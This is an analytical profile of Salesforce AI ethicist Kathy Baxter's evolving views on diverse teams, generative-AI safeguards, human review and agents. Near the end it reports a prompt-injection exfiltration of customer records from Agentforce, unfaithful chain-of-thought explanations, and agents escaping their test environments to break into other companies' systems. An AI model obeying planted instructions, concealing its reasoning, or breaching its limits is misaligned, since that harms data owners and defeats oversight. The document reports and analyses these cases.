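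Baxter concluded that training must address the team's own product and each person's job. In her 2018 post, she suggests questions for each role. A product manager should ask what a wrong prediction would cost the business, and a designer should ask what assumptions the default settings contain. She started with teams she already knew and used each small success to win over the next team.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on this kind of training. About 400 machine-learning engineers were asked to predict people's maths scores from job application details. Some engineers received training data with realistic gaps. Of these, one group also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and another received the reminder plus a jargon-free guide to correcting for the gaps. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making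 them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and these engineers produced worse models than those who got only the reminder.

This supports Baxter's view that awareness isn't enough. It also suggests that specific instructions can backfire if people can't apply them, so someone may have to work through them with the team.

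That requires a good relationship because, as Baxter says, nobody talks to the ethics police. So she tries to call people "in, not out". She told VentureBeat that when a team proposes another male scientist's name for a project, she suggests a woman's name or a neutral one. She thinks the work needs a calm temperament, because people stop listening when they feel their values are under attack. This approach suits colleagues who have overlooked a problem, but it is less likely to persuade a manager who understands the harm and wants to launch anyway.

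### Her changing case for diverse teams

In a 2018 post, Baxter made two claims for diverse teams. The first was that research shows they are more creative, diligent and hard-working, and that having more women, especially in top management, raises profits. The second was that they avoid gaps in products. Apple's HealthKit, launched in 2014, could track blood alcohol but not periods, and she thought a team with more women would probably have noticed the omission. She repeated both claims on the Salesforce Admins Podcast.

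By 2021 Baxter was more concerned with why companies lacked diverse teams. She told VentureBeat that she had stepped away from recruiting events and from courses that taught underrepresented staff how to advance. The events were based on the idea that there were too few candidates, and the courses left the people facing bias to fix it. She now thought the most serious cause was bias among the people who decide whom to hire and promote. Her own career may have influenced this view. At Oracle, older male administrators assumed she was a "diversity hire" and spoke to her slowly in small words. She worked to lose her Southern accent so they would take her seriously.

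Some companies bring in a diverse group only at the end, for adversarial testing. In 2024, Baxter told Fiddler AI that this is better than nothing but produces only "Band Aids", because the team patches each fault separately instead of designing a safer product. At the Salesforce AI Equality Summit that year, she said that a homogeneous group builds something that works "awesome for them" and less well for everyone else. She was partly returning to her 2018 advice, which had put building a diverse team first.

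### Do diverse teams perform better?

The best evidence suggests that team diversity makes little difference to performance on average. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 615 reports and found positive correlations for demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity. All were below 0.1, which means each type of diversity accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance. The link was somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, which may include designing AI.

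Diversity can also create friction that offsets its benefits. *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, found that members of demographically diverse teams were more likely to divide one another into "us" and "them". It didn't find that they exchanged and discussed information more thoroughly, which is the usual explanation for why diversity should help.

Some of the popular evidence that diversity improves performance is weak. The consultancy McKinsey reported that companies with more racially and ethnically diverse executives earned higher profits, but in 2024 Jeremiah Green and John Hand could not reproduce the result for large American companies. Another widely repeated claim is that diverse teams make better decisions 87 per cent of the time. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* points out that the study behind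 this claim compared diverse teams with individuals rather than with uniform teams.

Baxter's early claim about performance was therefore too strong. The evidence also doesn't support the claim that diversity damages performance. Harrington's *Team diversity and performance* advises employers not to make performance their only argument for diversity.

### Do they notice different harms?

A diverse team could notice a harm that others would miss, even if it performed no better on average. Some evidence comes from research cited in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), including a study of biomedical patents, in which more diverse inventors produced more diverse inventions. That fits the HealthKit example, although Baxter didn't know who had been on Apple's team.

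The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues is the main evidence against the idea that diverse teams reduce bias. They found no sign that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code, and concluded that biased predictions came mostly from biased data. But diversity did improve accuracy when predictions were averaged. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions cancelled more errors than averaging two men's, because the man's and woman's errors tended to be less alike.

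The engineers in that experiment had little chance to notice harm. As *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) points out, they worked alone on a task somebody else had defined, and the researchers had disguised the names of the data fields. An engineer who can't tell that a field contains first names has no reason to object to its use. The result is therefore weak evidence about Baxter's 2024 argument, which concerns choosing what to build.

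In a newer experiment on that earlier stage, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, 2026) gave 27 pairs of software students a list of possible features for a bank's lending system. Eight would make it fairer, and eight, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from poor neighbourhoods, risked making it unfair. The 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ student rejected an average of 5.23 of the unfair features, against 4.29 for the other pairs. But they gave top priority to fewer of the fair features, 1.69 against 2.21.

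The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected more features than the other pairs did, and almost all of the difference came from features that the other pairs had given a middling score. Both groups gave top priority to about the same number of unfair features, roughly one and a half per pair, so the LGBTQ-diverse pairs were no better at avoiding the worst mistakes.

The study is too small to settle the question, and the researchers did not test whether chance could explain the gap. They also chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after collecting the data, because that split gave two groups of similar size. The claim that diverse teams notice different harms is plausible but so far has little direct evidence.

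In her 2018 post, Baxter also says that teams that can't hire anyone new should ask for feedback from diverse colleagues elsewhere in the company and from the product's users.

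## How her message changed after generative AI

Baxter developed most of her advice on user research and diverse teams while Salesforce's AI mainly scored sales leads and sorted support requests. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, interviewers wanted to hear about AI that generates text, and she changed her examples.

### From unfair decisions to false answers

When the Radical AI hosts asked in 2020 for the biggest topics in AI ethics, Baxter chose AI that affects human rights, meaning systems that help decide who gets medical treatment, bail, housing or food aid. She already worried about chatbots and synthetic media (realistic but fake pictures, sound and video), but most of her examples involved AI judging people unfairly.

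Her January 2023 episode of the Salesforce Developer Podcast falls between the two periods. She called ChatGPT "the newest toy everybody is playing with" and said that people had already found ways round its safeguards. But when Birk asked why ethics matters to a company like Salesforce, she still talked about facial recognition and benefit claims. A year later, when Fiddler AI asked her about the risks organisations face, she began with accuracy and went on to toxic output, security, and models' carbon emissions and water use.

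In July 2024 she told Tech Brew that many risks of generative AI are the same as those of predictive AI, "but on steroids". She listed hallucination, in which a model makes up false information, among the new risks.

That is a fair description of bias. A predictive model might score women lower than men, and a generative model might describe them differently in thousands of emails, which is harder to measure. It fits toxicity less well, because a lead-scoring model produces only a number, which can't be toxic. That risk comes from earlier chatbots such as Tay.

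Baxter is right to call hallucination new. A classifier can misroute a refund request to the tax team, but it can only output labels its developers defined, whereas a generative model can produce a message promising the customer a refund under a policy that doesn't exist. Leaks are also a bigger danger, since a generative model can reproduce someone's address word for word.

### The five guidelines

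Goldman and Baxter (2023), in *Generative AI*, published five guidelines ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and called them "very much a work in progress".

| Guideline | What it asks for | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Let customers train models on their own data, and help users check uncertain answers | Highlight statistics and dates that need a second look |
| Safety | Test for bias, toxicity and robustness, and protect personal data | Send AI-written code to a test area before it goes live |
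| Honesty | Respect where data came from, get consent, and disclose AI content that nobody reviewed | Add a watermark |
| Empowerment | Decide which tasks to automate and which need human judgement | Write descriptions of images for people who can't see them |
| Sustainability | Use smaller models where possible | Choose a small, well-trained model that outperforms a large one |

One suggestion under accuracy was to explain a model's answers with chain-of-thought prompts, which make the model write out its reasoning. Three months later, Miles Turpin and colleagues cast doubt on such explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

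The honesty guideline is hard for Salesforce to follow alone. When an audience member asked Baxter how to teach machines to respect copyright, she replied that you teach humans, because they decide what goes into the model. But Salesforce also uses models that other companies trained. In September 2026 it released Koa, a specialised model for customer records. Albertson (2026) reports in *AI progress and responsibility* that Salesforce built Koa with a large set of synthetic data. That can reduce the need for real customers' records, but Koa is based on Nvidia's Nemotron, so Salesforce still depends on Nvidia's choice of training data.

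On sustainability, Baxter is right that generative AI uses more energy per task. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues found in *Power Hungry Processing* (2024) that generating text took over 20 times as much energy as classifying it. Each task still uses little energy. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second. The environmental impact comes from billions of prompts and from training, which Google's figure excludes.

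### Three safeguards and how they fail

Grounding is the main safeguard Baxter describes against hallucination. When a customer asks about refunds, for example, the system searches the company's own records for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then answer from those passages instead of from what it learned in training.

She told Tech Brew that this fails if the records are incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that the model can then hallucinate as much as it would without them. The model may invent a refund policy if the records don't include one, or repeat and cite last year's policy if they haven't been updated. The second mistake is harder to notice because the answer comes with a source.

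A source also helps only if people read it. Salesforce Futures, a company magazine, mentions an Air Canada chatbot that invented a policy. It told a grieving customer he could claim a discount after his trip, but linked to a page that said he couldn't. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay, rejecting its argument that he should have checked the page.

The second safeguard is masking, in which software looks for personal details such as names and phone numbers and hides them before the prompt reaches the model. "Maria Lopez wants a refund" might become "Person 1 wants a refund". Masking can miss a detail in an unusual format, and the remaining text can still identify someone, as "the mayor of our village" would.

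The third safeguard is a toxicity check on both the prompt and the model's reply. Baxter says companies must build this check separately for each language and region. For Spanish, she wants examples of offensive language from Spain, Argentina and Mexico as well as the United States. The verb *coger* is an everyday word for "take" in Spain but a vulgar word for having sex in Mexico and Argentina, so a check built in Spain would miss the vulgar use elsewhere, and one built in Mexico would block harmless messages in Spain.

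She says collecting these examples is very expensive and slow. That gives companies a reason to start with their largest markets, which leaves speakers of smaller languages and dialects with the weakest protection.

### When human review is only a rubber stamp

On the developer podcast, Baxter used an example from KFC in Germany to explain why people must oversee AI. In her account, KFC used AI to generate promotions from a holiday calendar, and one promotion offered free fried chicken on a day connected with the Holocaust.

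Some of her details are wrong. KFC sent the message on 9 November 2022, the anniversary of the Nazi pogrom known as Kristallnacht. It invited customers to treat themselves to chicken with cheese, but didn't offer free food. KFC blamed a "semi-automated" process linked to a calendar and said its staff had not properly followed the review procedure. Generative AI may not have been at fault, because simple software that pastes the name of each holiday into an advert could have made the same mistake. Her advice would still have worked, since a person checking the calendar would have removed that date.

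A year later she was more worried about reviewers who lack the information to judge a decision and so rubber-stamp it. She told Fiddler AI that a company relying on them may comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit.

She was referring to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which she said forbids companies to automate any decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whom to hire or fire. That overstates the law. When she spoke, Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to such decisions if they were based solely on automated processing, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception still had to let the person ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

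She was also too lenient about rubber-stamp reviews. European data protection authorities had already said that a token human check doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A company with a rubber-stamp reviewer may therefore be breaking the letter of the law as well as its spirit.

Research suggests that good information isn't enough to make a reviewer effective. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Although all the radiologists could see the scans and were trained to read them, the most experienced assessed only 46 per cent correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when it was right. For the least experienced, the figures were 20 and 80 per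 cent.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more benefit. Human review may therefore work better for the marketing emails Baxter has discussed since 2023 than for the bail and benefit decisions she discussed before. Adding AI also tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, so companies should choose reviewers who can outperform the system they are checking.

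### From assistants to agents

Baxter was already thinking about AI that acts for people. Salesforce's *How Companies Can Build Trustworthy AI Assistants* (2023) summarises a Harvard Business Review article by Baxter and her colleague Yoav Schlesinger. It describes AI assistants developing into "concierges" and then into agents that complete whole sequences of tasks. According to Salesforce Futures, the article lists four threats to trust in agents: "integration and amplification", lack of a human in the loop, poor data, and responsibility gaps. The first presumably means that an agent connected to many systems can spread one mistake through all of them. Baxter and Schlesinger (2024) discuss automated backstops and strict limits on an agent's permissions as precautions.

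These precautions became central to her latest long public statement, an essay on agents in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025). She writes that the debate has moved from whether people can build autonomous agents to which kinds of autonomy they should allow. For example, an agent that restocks a warehouse can do less damage than one that issues small loans in poor communities or dispatches ambulances.

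Her answer has three layers. Fixed rules, which she calls "deterministic scaffolding", block actions the agent must never take, such as sending out personal data. Within those rules, the agent plans and chooses its own actions. If something goes wrong, a "kill switch" lets people stop the agent, examine what it did and reverse it.

The human's role changed between the 2023 guidelines, in which a person reviews code before it goes live, and the 2025 framework, in which an agent may take many steps without asking anyone. Baxter therefore wants companies to monitor agents continuously and trace how they affect one another, although she admits that many lack the staff and tools. An undated Female Quotient profile quotes her saying that people must "question, validate, and guide" what AI produces. Someone supervising an agent that takes thousands of actions a day can do that only for a sample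 of the actions or for the riskiest ones.

A security flaw in Agentforce shows both the value and the limits of fixed rules. In September 2025, Noma Security described how an attacker could hide instructions in a web form that the public uses to contact a business. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, it followed the instructions and sent customer records to an outside address. That address was still on Salesforce's trusted list although it had expired, and the researchers had bought it for five dollars. Salesforce fixed the flaw by recovering the address and restricting agents to an enforced list. Salesforce needed a fixed rule because the agent couldn't reliably tell a customer's message from a command, but the old list had failed because nobody kept it up to date.

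Other harms are hard to capture in rules. Baxter calls the rules "binary", meaning that an action either breaks them or doesn't, and says they should block breaches of regulation, among other things. Such a rule can stop an agent from exporting a customer list, but not from discriminating in lending, because each refusal can look reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only across hundreds of loans. A kill switch would also come too late for people who had already lost a home or a job because of a refusal.

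### What she has said about jobs

Baxter told Fiddler AI that responsible AI should empower people and not end up "automating everybody out of jobs". When she first talked to Salesforce's customers about chatbots, many wanted to replace all their customer service staff, but she thought the technology of the time was nowhere near good enough. She was happy for a bot to reset her password, but she thought complicated problems would always need a person.

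The technology has since improved. In 2025 Benioff said on a podcast that AI agents had helped Salesforce cut its own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, a 44 per cent cut that TechRadar's *The people who will thrive* reports as around half. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of these employees to other work. The cut doesn't contradict Baxter's words, since thousands of support staff remain, but it achieves much of what those early customers wanted.

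Her essay appeared about two months later and doesn't mention the cuts. She writes that tasks within jobs are changing more than jobs are disappearing. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but her own company had cut thousands of support jobs. To prevent inequality, she recommends apprenticeships and training designed with the communities affected. Zahra Bahrololoumi, who runs Salesforce in the UK and Ireland, told TechRadar that companies that stop hiring beginners will later lack people who can manage AI agents.

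In January 2023, a laid-off user researcher told Baxter he was afraid that AI would take over the work. Baxter, a former user researcher herself, said she didn't think the work could ever be automated, because it takes human intuition to understand people's circumstances. She was more worried about designers, since publications were already using AI-generated pictures instead of paying illustrators.

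AI can now do at least part of a user researcher's job. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the results of interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI, more people than a human team could easily interview itself. An AI system conducted the interviews and asked follow-up questions, while human researchers helped to plan them and analyse the answers.

Her prediction holds up better for fieldwork. An AI interviewer can question people who agree to take part online, but Baxter begins by working out who else a product affects. For the Chicago police programme, that would have meant going to the neighbourhoods and talking to residents who had never heard of the software.

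### "We know how to do AI safely"

Baxter has said little about extreme risks from AI. In 2020 she told Radical AI that general AI, which could do most kinds of intellectual work, was "a long way off". She thought people should worry more about the AI already built into their phones and apartment buildings. In January 2024 she told Fiddler AI she didn't believe general AI was coming to kill us. "We know how to do AI safely," she said, provided everybody builds it responsibly and is open about how they do it.

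She said this while praising researchers, many of them women of colour, who had warned about AI early. One was Joy Buolamwini, who showed that facial analysis systems made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. Another was Timnit Gebru, who warned with her co-authors in 2021 that large language models absorb abusive language from their training data, use a lot of energy, and write fluently without understanding. Baxter pointed out that their warnings came long before those of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

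This is a good reason to listen to Buolamwini and Gebru, and to deal with harms that are already happening. It isn't evidence against extreme risks, because they can be right about biased facial analysis whether or not later systems escape human control. The practices Baxter lists in the interview, such as checking training data and testing for bias and toxicity, were designed mainly for the harms they described.

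Events in 2026 make her claim harder to defend. In *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, Kelly (2026) reports a series of incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their testing environments and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face.

Part of this supports Baxter, because engineers know how to cut a test computer off from the internet, and an agent on such a machine couldn't have reached another company. But isolation doesn't help once customers use an agent, because the agent needs access to other systems to do its job. Safety then depends partly on the agent staying within its limits, which these agents failed to do. This suggests that leading developers don't yet know how to make capable agents reliably safe, though it doesn't show that AI will kill people.

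According to Kelly, the break-ins helped make safety the main topic on the opening day of Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. On stage with Benioff, he called for more investment in safety and for standards that apply to every company. He was also there to help launch a joint product, so both men had a commercial interest in reassuring the audience.

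Amodei's appeal for common standards resembles Baxter's condition that everybody must build AI responsibly. Herrera (2026) reports in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* that Benioff told the industry to regulate itself or get sued. Baxter has been more willing to ask for new laws. She doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the break-ins or said whether she still thinks we know how to do AI safely.
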